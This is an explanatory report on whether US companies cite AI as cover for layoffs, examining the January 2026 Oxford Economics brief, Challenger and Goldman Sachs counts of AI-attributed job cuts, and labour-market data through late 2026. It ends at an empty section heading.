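# Are companies using AI as cover for layoffs? The Oxford Economics brief of January 2026 and the evidence for and against it

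## What Oxford Economics said in January 2026

During 2025, a growing number of US employers named artificial intelligence (AI) as a reason for cutting jobs, and economists have since argued over how far to believe them. A company may have replaced workers with AI, which economists call displacement. Or it may have cut staff because sales were weak or it had hired too many people, then blamed AI because that sounded better. Critics call this AI washing.

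On 7 January 2026, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics published a short research briefing, *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026), that saw little sign of firms replacing workers with AI on a large scale. The firm noted that employers blame ordinary business troubles far more often than they blame AI, and it suspected that some of the companies that do name AI are trying to make bad news look better. Newspapers and trade magazines in several countries reported on the brief within days, often in stronger terms than the firm had used.

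### The firm and its brief

Oxford Economics is a company, not a department of the university. John Walker and Templeton College, Oxford, set it up as a joint venture in 1981, according to its *About Us* page. It employs more than 450 economists and analysts. Its clients, which include central banks, asset managers, energy companies, governments and consumer brands, subscribe to its forecasts or commission research. The firm also does paid research on AI. *The economics of AI* lists Adobe, SAP, KPMG and PwC among the firm's partners, all of which sell AI products or advise on them. That gives the firm some commercial stake in AI's reputation, though its summary of the brief mentions no sponsor and credits only the in-house team that covers the world economy.

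Ben May, the firm's director of global macro research, spoke to the press about the brief. He joined in 2014 after seven years at the Bank of England and six at Capital Economics, another forecasting firm, according to his staff profile.

The full text of the brief is behind a registration form, according to Workplace Insight's *Evidence of AI-driven job losses remains limited, says Oxford Economics report*. Its contents are publicly known from the firm's few-sentence summary and from journalists' accounts. The fullest accounts are MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI's Jobs Disruption Is More Nuanced Than Feared* and ITPro's *Businesses aren't laying off staff because of AI*, which quotes the brief at length. These two accounts agree closely on what the brief contains.

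### The job market at the end of 2025

American employers were hiring few people and dismissing few at the time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the government's employment statistics agency, surveys a sample of employers every month about vacancies, hires and departures (JOLTS). *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), which published the November results on the same day as the brief, estimated that employers hired 5.1 million people that month and that 5.1 million left their jobs. Of those who left, 3.2 million quit and 1.7 million were counted under "layoffs and discharges", which covers dismissals by the employer for any reason.

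December was much the same, with 1.8 million layoffs and discharges, or 1.1% of all jobs. By then unemployed Americans outnumbered job vacancies by almost a million, the widest gap since 2017 outside the pandemic, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the jobs website's research arm.

The number of jobs had nearly stopped growing. Ma (2026), in *Top analyst warns the economy is figuring out how to grow*, reported that employment grew by 181,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. The government first estimated the 2025 gain at 584,000 and revised it down only after the brief came out, so the job market was weaker than it appeared in early January.

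Even so, the unemployment rate rose only from 4% to 4.4% over the year. The supply of workers had also almost stopped growing, because the native-born population was ageing and immigration had fallen steeply. Economists at JPMorgan thought that 15,000 new jobs a month might soon be enough to hold unemployment steady, down from 50,000 in the past. Fortune (2025) reported that the bank's chief US economist, Michael Feroli, had told clients that firms unsure of the next six months were reluctant to add or cut staff. In a market like this, people who have jobs are fairly safe, but people looking for their first job have a hard time finding one.

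Announced job cuts, by contrast, rose 58% in 2025 to 1,206,374, according to the *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) by Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The outplacement firm, which employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work, adds up the layoff plans that employers make public and sorts them by the reason given. Unlike the BLS figure, its total covers only these announced plans. American employers dismiss about 1.7 million people a month, or some 20 million a year, so the announced cuts are equal to roughly 6% of all dismissals. They can therefore jump by more than half while an ordinary worker's risk of dismissal hardly changes.

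But announced cuts are what make the news. Amazon said in October 2025 that it would cut about 14,000 office jobs. NewsNation's *AI isn't behind most layoffs* linked the decision to the company's growing investment in AI, while ITPro reported that Amazon had blamed bureaucracy. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said that AI had already let it do without thousands of customer support jobs. Fortune (2025) found that people on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers, were mentioning layoffs and job insecurity more often than in March 2020, when the pandemic began. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, was more cautious when asked in December about AI and the slowdown in jobs, answering that "it's not a big part of the story yet".

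Much of the argument depends on whether job losses are cyclical or structural. Cyclical losses reverse when the economy recovers. For example, an accountancy firm whose clients are spending less lets people go, then hires again when business picks up. Structural losses last because the work is now done differently. If software prepares the accounts, those jobs will not come back with the next upturn. The two look the same in a single month's unemployment figures, so economists need other evidence.

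### The reasoning

Oxford Economics noted that employers cited AI for only about one in twenty of the job cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2025, and cited market and economic conditions more than four times as often. It also noted that the cuts attributed to AI were very few compared with the 1.5 to 1.8 million American workers who lose their jobs in a typical month.

This is evidence about the causes that firms cite. An employer may cite restructuring when the reason is AI, or cite AI when it has lost customers. Based on the public evidence, Oxford Economics does not appear to have made its own estimate of the share of layoffs caused by AI, weak demand or over-hiring.

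Oxford Economics thought the count of layoffs attributed to AI was more likely to be too high than too low, because blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or past hiring mistakes. It presented this as a suspicion about "some firms". The published accounts give a motive for AI washing but don't measure how common it is, and the count could instead be too low if other companies have reasons to keep quiet about AI.

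Oxford Economics looked at labour productivity, or output per hour worked, which can be measured without relying on companies to be honest about why they cut jobs. If AI were doing the work of large numbers of dismissed people, companies would be producing as much as before with fewer hours of labour, and productivity growth should be speeding up. The firm wrote that it generally was not. It also thought weaker job markets and a growing supply of graduates were more likely explanations for the rise in unemployment among recent graduates, which many commentators had taken as proof that AI was taking over junior work.

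Much of the coverage missed a qualification in the brief. Oxford Economics accepted that unemployment had risen more in sectors that use more AI, and that AI might be part of the reason. A company that wants to try out AI may cut staff to pay for it. In that case people have lost their jobs because of AI spending, but, as ITPro quoted the brief, "this doesn't necessarily mean AI has replaced workers". So although Oxford Economics denied that companies were replacing workers with AI at scale, it did not rule out that some of the workers laid off would still have their jobs if AI did not exist. The distinction matters for a forecast because a company that cut staff to pay for an experiment may need them back if the experiment fails.

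Oxford Economics also gave reasons to expect any change to come slowly. Surveys suggested that AI use had levelled off or slipped in large American firms, where it would expect displacement first. Saving time on one task does little for a company's total output if the next step is still slow, and reorganising a whole chain of work has historically taken years. Employers use AI to sift job applications faster, but jobseekers also use it to send more of them, so the result may just be more applications from people who do not fit the job. The brief cited Klarna as a cautionary example. The Swedish payments company's chief executive planned to reverse part of 700 AI-linked job cuts after customer service got worse.

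Oxford Economics decided not to change its forecasts. TechRadar's *Could AI be a scapegoat in layoffs?* quotes the firm as seeing no "compelling evidence" for substantially raising its near-term forecasts of either productivity or unemployment. Job losses would have to be large to justify a higher unemployment forecast. The American labour force numbers about 170 million, so some 170,000 more people would have to be out of work for the unemployment rate to rise by a tenth of a percentage point. AI could destroy tens of thousands of jobs a year, which would be serious for the occupations affected, without giving a forecaster any reason to revise.

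### The hedges

The firm's own summary is more guarded than its reputation. It first accepts that, on anecdotal evidence, sectors vulnerable to automation are already losing jobs. Its denial applies to firms "overall", and the economists doubted only that AI would push unemployment up heavily over "the next few years". That prediction is consistent with a moderate rise in those years and a heavy one later.

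At the end of the summary, the economists noted that productivity is not accelerating but warned that this "could change quickly" if AI keeps developing fast and a wide range of firms adopts it. They kept their earlier view that AI may eventually displace many workers in some sectors. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East described them as treating a sharp AI shock as a risk rather than the baseline, the outcome forecasters think most likely. A reader could agree with the whole brief and still think it prudent to prepare for large job losses.

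### What the press made of it

"Corporate fiction", the phrase most often attached to the brief, comes from the headline of a Fortune article published the same day, Lichtenberg (2026), *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*. The phrase is not in any passage that journalists quoted from the brief. The article also described a "more cynical corporate strategy" and mixed the firm's findings with remarks from people who had no part in the brief, including Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton. *AI Layoffs Branded a 'Corporate Fiction' by Oxford Economics*, in IBTimes UK, then attributed "corporate fiction" to the economists.

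Other outlets dropped the qualifications. Greenberg, in *Are AI-related Enterprise Layoffs Being Overblown?*, summed up the finding as "it's just the economy". ITPro ran a headline saying that businesses were not laying off staff because of AI and were using it as an excuse, although the article quoted the cautious wording in full. The firm had written that it suspected some companies of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". That is a much weaker claim than that AI layoffs are invented, and it is consistent with a fair number of them being real.

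### Follow-ups in 2026

Five weeks after the brief, Michael Pearce, the firm's chief US economist, gave AI slightly more weight in an outlook for the American economy. Pearce expected output to grow by 2.8% in 2026 while employers added fewer than 40,000 jobs a month. In Ma's account, Pearce blamed weak demand for workers on uncertainty about government policy and on past over-hiring, with AI "poised to weigh on payrolls, too". Pearce thought productivity was improving mostly for other reasons, such as a strong phase of the business cycle and earlier spending on research, and expected AI to contribute more later in the decade. Pearce compared the situation to the early 2000s, when companies had also over-hired, technology was lifting productivity, and the economy recovered without adding many jobs.

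In *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions*, published on 19 March 2026, the firm called mass unemployment caused by AI "improbable", because AI would have to raise productivity enormously and do so mainly by replacing workers. So far, it argued, there was plenty of evidence of AI helping workers do their jobs better. It added that earlier technologies had created some jobs while destroying others. If AI did hold down prices and leave many people out of work, central banks would probably cut interest rates and governments would spend more or tax less, which would raise demand and hiring.

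*AI dystopia isn't just around the corner* (2026), a companion summary of the same date, put the likely gain in productivity at around 3% over the next decade. That averages about 0.3% a year, far too little to cause mass layoffs. Much of the reassurance depends on this estimate, and the firm acknowledged that AI might prove better at automating jobs than earlier technologies were. The appeal to government policy is also limited, because lower interest rates help when customers are spending too little but do less for people whose skills employers no longer need.

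If AI speeds up particular tasks without yet raising productivity across a whole economy, as Oxford Economics said in January when discussing bottlenecks, then the firm's March argument is compatible with its January finding of no acceleration in productivity.

The firm's position had not changed by the end of April. In *The work AI can't do (but I can)*, a post on the firm's website, Ramoff (2026) wrote that Oxford Economics was "not seeing meaningful job losses due to AI". Ramoff was a research intern about to enter the job market, and the post is a personal essay rather than a forecast. Ramoff also reported that many companies were cutting back on entry-level recruitment.

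## How the one-in-twenty figure was reached, and what it became in 2026

Oxford Economics took its one-in-twenty figure from Challenger, Gray & Christmas's monthly count of announced job cuts. By November 2026, the share of those cuts attributed to AI had risen to about one in five, partly because layoffs for other reasons fell. Both figures cover a much smaller group of layoffs than many headlines suggested.

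### How the firm compiles its count

The firm's researchers collect layoff plans from public statements and government filings, according to HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, says the count uses mass-layoff data from state labour departments. For each plan, the researchers record the number of jobs, the industry, the location and the reason.

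Challenger, Gray & Christmas takes the reason for each job cut from the employer and does not verify it, as Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) notes. The firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) sorts the year's cuts under 28 headings, one of which is "No Reason Provided". The 28 numbers add up to the year's total of 1,206,374, so each job appears under only one heading. But announcements often don't fit a single heading. A company may say in one press release that sales are down and that AI will take over some of the work. Challenger then has to pick a heading or divide the jobs between two, and the report gives no rule for doing so.

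Challenger, Gray & Christmas first listed AI as a reason for job cuts in its report for May 2023, according to Fox Business' *AI cost nearly 4,000 people in the U.S. their jobs, report says*. Employers blamed AI for 3,900 of the 80,089 cuts that month, and all 3,900 were at technology companies, according to the firm's *May 2023 Layoffs Jump on Tech, Retail, Auto* (2023). From May 2023 to the end of 2024, employers attributed about 17,000 cuts to AI, fewer than in November 2026 alone.

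The firm also counted 20,219 cuts in 2025 under a separate heading, "Technological Update (possibly AI)". Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, told reporters in mid-2025 that employers were using the term "technological update" more than they had in the past decade. He suspected that some AI cuts were being recorded under that heading.

The timing supports that suspicion. In the first half of 2025, HR Dive reported, employers attributed about 20,000 cuts to technology in general and only 75 to AI by name. In the second half, they attributed almost 55,000 to AI and, judging by the year-end total, at most a few hundred to technological updates. Employers may have started to say "AI" instead of "technology", or the firm's researchers may have started to sort similar statements differently.

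Relabelling can't explain the whole increase, though. If technological updates had continued at 20,000 per half-year under the new name, about 35,000 AI-attributed cuts would still be unexplained. But the 2025 number does depend partly on how cuts were labelled. Adding the two headings together raises the share for the first eleven months from 4.7% to 6.4%.

### What the count leaves out

The tally omits the many dismissals that employers never announce and, as CME Group warns, jobs that a company cuts in small batches over a longer period. It also omits posts that companies quietly stop filling. If a bank lets its call centre shrink from 200 people to 150 by not replacing those who leave, and doesn't announce it, the researchers have nothing to record. This gap may matter more for AI than for most other causes, because a company that expects software to take over some of its work can often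 wait for people to leave, while a retailer that is running out of money has to dismiss people quickly.

On the other hand, the count includes some jobs that nobody is dismissed from. Companies sometimes drop or shrink the cuts they announce. The firm notes that some of the reductions are workers who will take early retirement or other offers to leave. According to CME Group, the count does not separate layoffs from attrition (people leaving without being replaced), or cuts due next month from cuts due years later. The numbers are also not seasonally adjusted, and employers usually announce few layoffs in December, so a fall from November to December is weak evidence of a change in the economy.

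Because of these errors in both directions, the total is best read as a record of employers' publicly stated plans.

### The 2025 figures

TechRadar and Fortune (2026) reported that the brief put AI at 4.5% of job losses in the first eleven months of 2025. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report November 2025* (2025), employers attributed 54,694 of 1,170,821 cuts to AI, which is 4.7%.

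The full-year figures do come to 4.5%. December added 35,553 cuts, only 142 of them attributed to AI, which lowered the share. But the firm released the December report on 8 January, the day after the brief came out. The economists may have seen the December total early, or someone may have made a small mistake. The firm did correct an error in its November report, but that error was in the comparison with 2024 and didn't change the 2025 total. The difference between 4.7% and 4.5% hardly matters for the argument, since one is about one in 21 and the other about one in 22.

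The other reasons employers gave in those eleven months put the AI figure in context.

| Reason given, January to November 2025 | Announced job cuts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal cuts by DOGE | 293,753 | 25.1% |
| Market and economic conditions | 245,086 | 20.9% |
| Closing of a store, unit or department | 178,531 | 15.2% |
| Restructuring | 128,255 | 11.0% |
| Cost-cutting | 80,417 | 6.9% |
| AI | 54,694 | 4.7% |
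| Bankruptcy | 38,813 | 3.3% |
| No reason given | 21,918 | 1.9% |
| Technological update (possibly AI) | 20,219 | 1.7% |
| Tariffs | 7,908 | 0.7% |
| All other reasons | 101,227 | 8.6% |

By these numbers, employers cited economic conditions about 4.5 times as often as AI. But closing, restructuring and cost-cutting describe what a company did, not why. A company may restructure because demand has fallen, because it has merged with a rival, or because software now does part of the work. These three headings cover 387,203 cuts, a third of the total and seven times as many as the AI heading. If AI caused one in seven of them, the AI figure would double. They could equally include cuts caused by weak demand, so they don't favour either side, but they make it unsafe to treat 4.7% as an estimate of the share of announced cuts that AI caused.

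Employers named tariffs as the reason for fewer than 8,000 job cuts in a year when retailers announced more than 90,000, and the firm listed tariff uncertainty among the pressures on those retailers. When a cause acts through higher prices and cautious customers, employers are likely to cite "economic conditions" or "closing" instead, and AI can also act indirectly.

### One in twenty of what?

A quarter of the 2025 cuts came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government. These cuts fell on the federal workforce and its contractors, so they aren't evidence of whether companies were replacing people with AI. Without them, 877,068 cuts remain and the AI share rises to 6.2%, or one in sixteen. Also excluding the 30,034 cuts that employers blamed on lost federal funding, other federal cuts and the government shutdown raises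 the share to 6.5%. The 6.2% figure is still small, but it is fairer than 4.5% for a claim about firms.

The share is far lower when measured against all dismissals. The 54,694 AI-attributed cuts work out at about 5,000 a month, while Oxford Economics put total dismissals at 1.5 to 1.8 million a month. AI-attributed cuts were therefore roughly 0.3% of dismissals, or one in every 300 to 360. TechRadar wrote that AI accounted for "around one in 20 US job losses", but that figure applies only to cuts that employers announced.

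The 0.3% figure is closer to a minimum for how often employers would name AI than to a best estimate. It compares AI-attributed cuts from the small part of the job market where employers announce their reasons with dismissals from the whole market. When a small accounting firm lets two clerks go, nobody records its reason. If all employers had blamed AI as often as the non-federal ones in the count, they would have attributed around 100,000 cuts a month to it instead of 5,000. That is very unlikely, because much ordinary turnover is in work such as building and catering, where current AI can do few of the tasks. The figure also doesn't measure how often AI was really the cause.

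The share was higher among large listed companies. Fortune (2025) described an analysis by Goldman Sachs economist Ronnie Walker of what nearly all S&P 500 companies had told investors about their third-quarter results. Just over 15% of the layoffs the companies mentioned were related to AI, a share that had risen through 2025. These companies have the money to adopt AI early, and their investors want to hear about it.

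The comparison with all dismissals is the better guide to how likely an ordinary worker is to lose a job to AI. Announced cuts, excluding federal ones, are more useful for studying what large employers tell the public.

### The 2026 figures

Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, according to *Human Resources Director*. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put total cuts at 692,510, so the share attributed to AI was 20.6%, up from 4.7% a year earlier.

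| January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All announced job cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| AI-attributed cuts | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| Cuts for every other reason | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −51% |
| Cuts blamed on economic conditions | 245,086 | 155,638 | −36% |
| Cuts by government employers | 308,091 | 23,794 | −92% |
| AI share of all announced cuts | 4.7% | 20.6% | |

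The share grew 4.4-fold because AI-attributed cuts rose to 2.6 times their earlier number while total announced cuts fell to 0.59 times theirs (2.6 / 0.59 = 4.4). If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the AI share would have reached about 12%. If employers had attributed no more cuts to AI than in 2025, the share would still have risen to 9.0%, because they announced fewer other layoffs.

The total fell mainly because the federal cuts ended. Government employers announced 284,000 fewer cuts than in 2025, about 60% of the overall decline. Most of the rest came from retail and warehousing, which both had a bad 2025. Among all other employers, the total fell by 22% and the AI share rose from 6.3% to 21.3%, assuming that government employers hardly ever cited AI as a reason. The share therefore slightly more than tripled, instead of quadrupling as it did with government included, and most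 of the increase came from growth in AI-attributed cuts.

This weakens one of the comparisons Oxford Economics made in January, because in 2026 employers attributed only 1.1 times as many job cuts to economic conditions as to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported 130,531 cuts for economic conditions through October, and employers announced another 25,107 in November. AI was the most common reason employers gave in every month from March to July, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for July.

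The comparison with all dismissals has held up much better. The 2026 figure averages about 13,000 AI-attributed cuts a month. If employers were still dismissing 1.5 to 1.8 million people a month, that would be 0.7% to 0.9% of the total, which is nearly three times the 2025 share but still small. Even the increase would be hard to detect in the government's survey, whose estimate rose by about 100,000 between November and December 2025.

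### A few announcements move the numbers

The monthly figures vary too much to reflect how quickly companies are adopting AI. Employers attributed 6,280 cuts to AI in November 2025 and 142 in December. In March 2026 the number was 15,341, a quarter of all the cuts announced that month, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. It reached a record 38,579 in May, or 40% of the month's total. From August to October it averaged about 2,900 a month, with 1,265 in October, before rising to 20,992 in November.

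A single large employer can dominate a month's AI layoffs, so the count at the end of October was not sound evidence that such layoffs were fading, nor was the count five weeks later sound evidence that they were growing.

The industry figures show this. Telecommunications companies announced 15,139 cuts in November 2025, which Smith's *November Challenger Report* attributes mostly to Verizon's plan to eliminate more than 13,000 jobs. In December they announced 176. Warehousing companies announced 47,878 cuts in October 2025 and 2,094 in November. Goldman Sachs (2025) removed one announcement of warehouse layoffs from October's private-sector total and found that the total was still the highest outside a recession. Other uses of these figures need the same kind of check.

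The jump in AI-attributed cuts in November 2026 seems to have come largely from a handful of companies. Consumer products makers announced 16,807 cuts, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and insurers announced a record 5,711. Andy Challenger said employers in both industries were now joining technology companies in citing AI. Their combined total of 22,518 is close to the 20,992 cuts that employers attributed to AI across the whole economy, although the two totals may not cover the same jobs. Ohio led all states with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. That figure probably reflects one announcement by Procter & Gamble, which plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The company is based in Cincinnati, and Challenger's firm sometimes records cuts at a company's headquarters.

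A plan like that distorts the timing of the count. The firm counts a job cut when the employer announces it, so jobs that may not disappear until 2030 can go into the total for November 2026. If the employer carries out the plan steadily, there will be no new announcement to count in 2027 or 2028, even though people will be leaving in both years. The size of the plan is also uncertain. The top of the range is 50% higher than the bottom, but the firm has to record a single number.

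Multi-year plans also make it harder to compare announced cuts with monthly dismissals. Spread over four years, 10,000 announced cuts would come to about 200 a month, and some of those people would have retired or found other jobs anyway. As more employers announce long-range targets, the count of announced cuts becomes a worse measure of how many workers are losing their jobs that month.

Even so, one or two announcements do not explain the whole increase in 2026. Excluding November and the record month of May, employers attributed 82,822 cuts to AI in the other nine months. That is about 9,200 a month, compared with 5,000 a month in 2025 with its largest months included. The AI share in those nine months was 16%. Employers were plainly citing AI more often, but the count cannot show how much of the change came from AI's effect on jobs and how much from the way employers explained cuts.

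### Goldman Sachs's count

Goldman Sachs publishes a similar count. Lichtenberg reported that Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, economists at the bank, had found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 193,226 over the same period, so the bank's figure is about 8% higher. For October 2026 alone, Goldman counted roughly 1,200 and Challenger 1,265.

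The agreement suggests that the counting is accurate. It provides little independent evidence that AI caused the layoffs, because Goldman Sachs also includes a layoff only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason. If a company exaggerated the role of AI, that would affect both counts. Both also leave out hiring freezes and teams that shrank as people left.

As of June 2026, a Goldman Sachs model put the net loss from AI at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. Employers attributed more cuts than that to AI, about 16,000 a month from January to July, based on the total in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The model estimates a change in employment, which can include people companies never hired, while the employers' figure counts planned cuts that may be years away.

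## Weak demand, slower growth and past over-hiring as causes of layoffs

Oxford Economics attributed most job losses to cyclical slowdowns and past over-hiring, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Economists can check for these causes in data on sales, headcounts and hiring, without relying on employers' stated reasons. Over-hiring fits the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023 well but those of 2026 poorly. Employers across the economy dismissed unusually few people in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with either a slump in demand or a wave of AI layoffs.

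### How ordinary causes lead to layoffs

Falling orders are the simplest cause of layoffs. A furniture maker that sells a fifth fewer tables needs fewer hours of work. It first cuts overtime and lets temporary staff go, then starts laying off employees.

A company can also have too many staff while its sales are rising. Suppose a software company with 1,000 employees expects sales to grow by 20% and hires 200 people in advance. If sales grow by only 5%, it has about 150 more people than it needs. So layoffs at a growing, profitable company don't prove that AI has taken over the work.

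Companies made the same mistake on a larger scale when they over-hired from 2020 to 2022. People shopped, worked and entertained themselves online during the pandemic, and many companies hired as if this would continue at the same rate.

Companies don't always dismiss surplus staff immediately. Finding and training replacements is expensive, so an employer that expects business to pick up may keep more people than it needs, which economists call labour hoarding. Employers who had struggled to fill jobs in 2021 had good reason to do this, and layoffs can therefore come years after the hiring mistake that led to them.

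A company can shed some surplus staff by not replacing people who quit. If it hires nobody, a 10% surplus is gone in about five months when 2% of the staff leave each month, or about ten months when 1% leave. When workers worry about finding another job, fewer quit, and the company must either dismiss the surplus staff or keep paying them.

Oxford Economics thought US productivity had jumped after the pandemic because companies were making better use of workers they had hoarded. If companies had already found work for those people, they had fewer spare staff to dismiss in 2025, so hoarding can explain fewer of that year's layoffs.

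Higher interest rates cut jobs in two ways. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023. Borrowing to buy houses, cars and machinery became more expensive, so the companies that make these products lost customers. Young, unprofitable technology companies also found it harder to raise money, because investors could now earn a decent return on government bonds. Rates were still a concern at the end of 2026, when CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) listed them, along with inflation, as pressures on employers.

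A tariff is a tax on imports. A shop that imports its stock can raise prices and lose customers, or absorb the tax and earn less, and either way it may cut staff. Companies that don't know what next year's tariff will be may also put off hiring.

Cuts in federal spending affect jobs well beyond the government's own workforce. Many charities and other non-profits depend on federal grants. According to Blumenfeld, non-profits announced 5,640 job cuts in all of 2024, 28,696 in the first eleven months of 2025 and 22,487 in the same months of 2026. The 2026 figure is only 22% lower than the year before, while cuts announced by government employers fell by 92%. That would make sense if non-profits were still spending their last grants when the federal layoffs ended.

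### Did technology companies hire too many people?

Headcounts are a better test of over-hiring than press releases. The figures below come from the companies' annual reports and are for December of each year, except Microsoft's, which are for June.

| Company | 2019 | Peak | 2023 | Growth to peak | Change from peak to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 798,000 | 1,608,000 (2021) | 1,525,000 | +102% | −5% |
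| Meta | 45,000 | 86,000 (2022) | 67,000 | +92% | −22% |
| Alphabet | 119,000 | 190,000 (2022) | 183,000 | +60% | −4% |
| Microsoft | 144,000 | 221,000 (2022) | 221,000 | +53% | 0% |

Meta is the clearest case of over-hiring. Its workforce grew by 20% in 2022 while its revenue fell by 1%. Early that November, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it announced its first mass layoff, of 11,000 people. Generative AI is therefore a very unlikely cause.

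The companies that grew fastest tended to cut most, but four companies are too few to establish a pattern. Amazon is also a poor comparison because most of its employees work in warehouses and delivery, where turnover is high. Among the other three, the companies that grew faster also cut more, but that order would occur by chance one time in six.

Layoffs also don't always show up in a company's total headcount. Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts in January 2023 but employed as many people that June as it had a year earlier, because it was hiring for other jobs. A company that replaces recruiters with AI engineers is changing its mix of jobs, not just returning to its old size.

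Job advertisements went through a similar boom and bust. Indeed's index of US software job postings, set at 100 in February 2020, more than doubled by early 2022. Postings had been falling for months when ChatGPT appeared, and by early 2025 the index was at about 65. Over-hiring and higher interest rates explain the start of that fall better than AI does. They are a less convincing explanation for the end of it, because a company with too many developers may stop advertising for a while, but postings should return to near their old level once the surplus has gone.

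Over-hiring remained a common explanation for layoffs in late 2025. Employers announced 153,074 job cuts that October, almost three times as many as a year earlier, and technology and warehousing had the most. "Some industries are correcting after the hiring boom of the pandemic," Andy Challenger said in Bloomberg Law's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025).

Over-hiring in 2021 becomes a weaker explanation each year. If technology companies were only correcting that mistake, their job cuts should have been fading by 2026. Instead, they announced 178,450 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 16% more than in the same months of 2025, while employers outside technology and government announced 31% fewer. Meta had already resumed hiring and employed about 74,000 people at the end of 2024, which suggests it no longer had thousands of surplus staff.

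Something else was probably adding to the layoffs. AI may have been doing more of the work, or companies may have been saving on wages to pay for data centres. Headcounts can't separate these possibilities, because the industry that over-hired most visibly is also one of the best placed to use AI.

### Employers choose the traditional reasons too

The "more traditional drivers" of layoffs that Oxford Economics set against AI come from employers' own statements too, and nobody checks those either.

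Blaming "economic conditions" is convenient for a chief executive because it puts the fault outside the company. A retailer may cite the economy when it has really lost customers to a better-run rival. Companies can use "restructuring" to hide any cause, and ITPro noted that major companies had used the word for job cuts they loosely blamed on AI.

The comparison is weakest for over-hiring, because the published accounts of the brief give no count of layoffs that employers blamed on this cause. Such a count would be of little use anyway if companies do hide their hiring mistakes.

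Sales and output are a better check on weak demand, and in 2025 they did not look weak. In *This is the worst the jobs market has looked*, Pringle (2025) reports estimates that the US economy grew 3.8% in the second quarter and 3.3% in the third. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, warned that these figures might be too high, partly because a government shutdown had left gaps in the data and partly because the job market was so poor. Demand may therefore have been weaker than it seemed. But if the estimates were right, weak demand across the economy can't explain the low hiring, though particular industries may still have been struggling.

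### What happened in 2026

In November 2025 economists at Goldman Sachs thought layoffs might be starting to rise, but the increase they feared did not happen. They had been especially worried because people who lost their jobs were finding it harder than usual to get new ones.

| Measure | Late 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs and discharges, share of jobs | 1.1% (December) | 1.0% (October) |
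| New claims for unemployment benefit, one week in early November | 228,000 | 200,000 |
| Hires in the month | 5.1 million (November) | 5.4 million (September) |
| Vacancies, as a rate | 4.0% (December) | 4.6% (October) |
| Unemployment rate | 4.4% (December) | 4.0% (November) |

New claims for unemployment benefit are a quick guide to layoffs because the government publishes them every week. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that their four-week average was 195,000 in early November 2026, the lowest on record. In September, employers hired the equivalent of 3.4% of all jobs and dismissed 1.6 million people, or 1% of all jobs.

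The November jobs report was much weaker. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls than in October, although analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The government also cut its earlier estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs.

Unemployment fell to 4.0% all the same, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. The rate covers only people who have a job or are looking for one, so it can fall when people stop looking. Over the year the labour force shrank by a million. If all those people had stayed in it without finding work, the rate would have been about 4.6%, higher than in December 2025. That is an upper limit, since many had probably retired or left the country, but the fall in unemployment is still weak evidence of a healthy job market. The benefit claims are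 stronger evidence that layoffs were rare.

Economists disagreed about what the report meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wanted a job had one and employers were running out of people to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and pointed out that few industries were hiring. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas expected the economy to keep growing with few new jobs, because each worker was producing more.

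Layoffs became rarer as business improved, as would be expected if weak demand had caused many of the layoffs in 2025. Employers also announced about a third fewer cuts for economic reasons. There were still signs of trouble in November. Hourly pay had risen by 3% in a year and prices by 3.7%, so an hour's wages bought less, and leisure and hospitality businesses, which depend on people having money to spare, lost 31,000 jobs. But a general slump would normally bring more layoffs, and unemployment claims were at a record low.

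The figures are stronger evidence against the idea that companies were replacing workers with AI on a large scale. AI systems improved greatly during 2026, and more employers said they were cutting jobs because of them, yet the overall layoff rate hardly moved. That doesn't rule out losses in particular occupations. A bank could replace 500 clerks while restaurants dismissed 500 fewer waiters, and the national rate would stay the same. A low layoff rate also doesn't show whether companies are using AI to avoid hiring. Testing that requires evidence from the jobs and firms most exposed to AI.

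Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that employers advertised 214,000 more jobs in October than in September. Vacancies rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, but fell overall elsewhere. Many people expect AI to replace staff in both of these fields. The figures cover only one month and the vacancies may never turn into hires, but they are a small sign that employers in these fields were still trying to recruit people.

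Labour hoarding may also have kept layoffs down. When the workforce is shrinking, a company that dismisses someone may struggle to replace them later, so some employers may be keeping people whose work AI could already do, at least while business is good.

### Goldman Sachs expects the layoffs in the next recession

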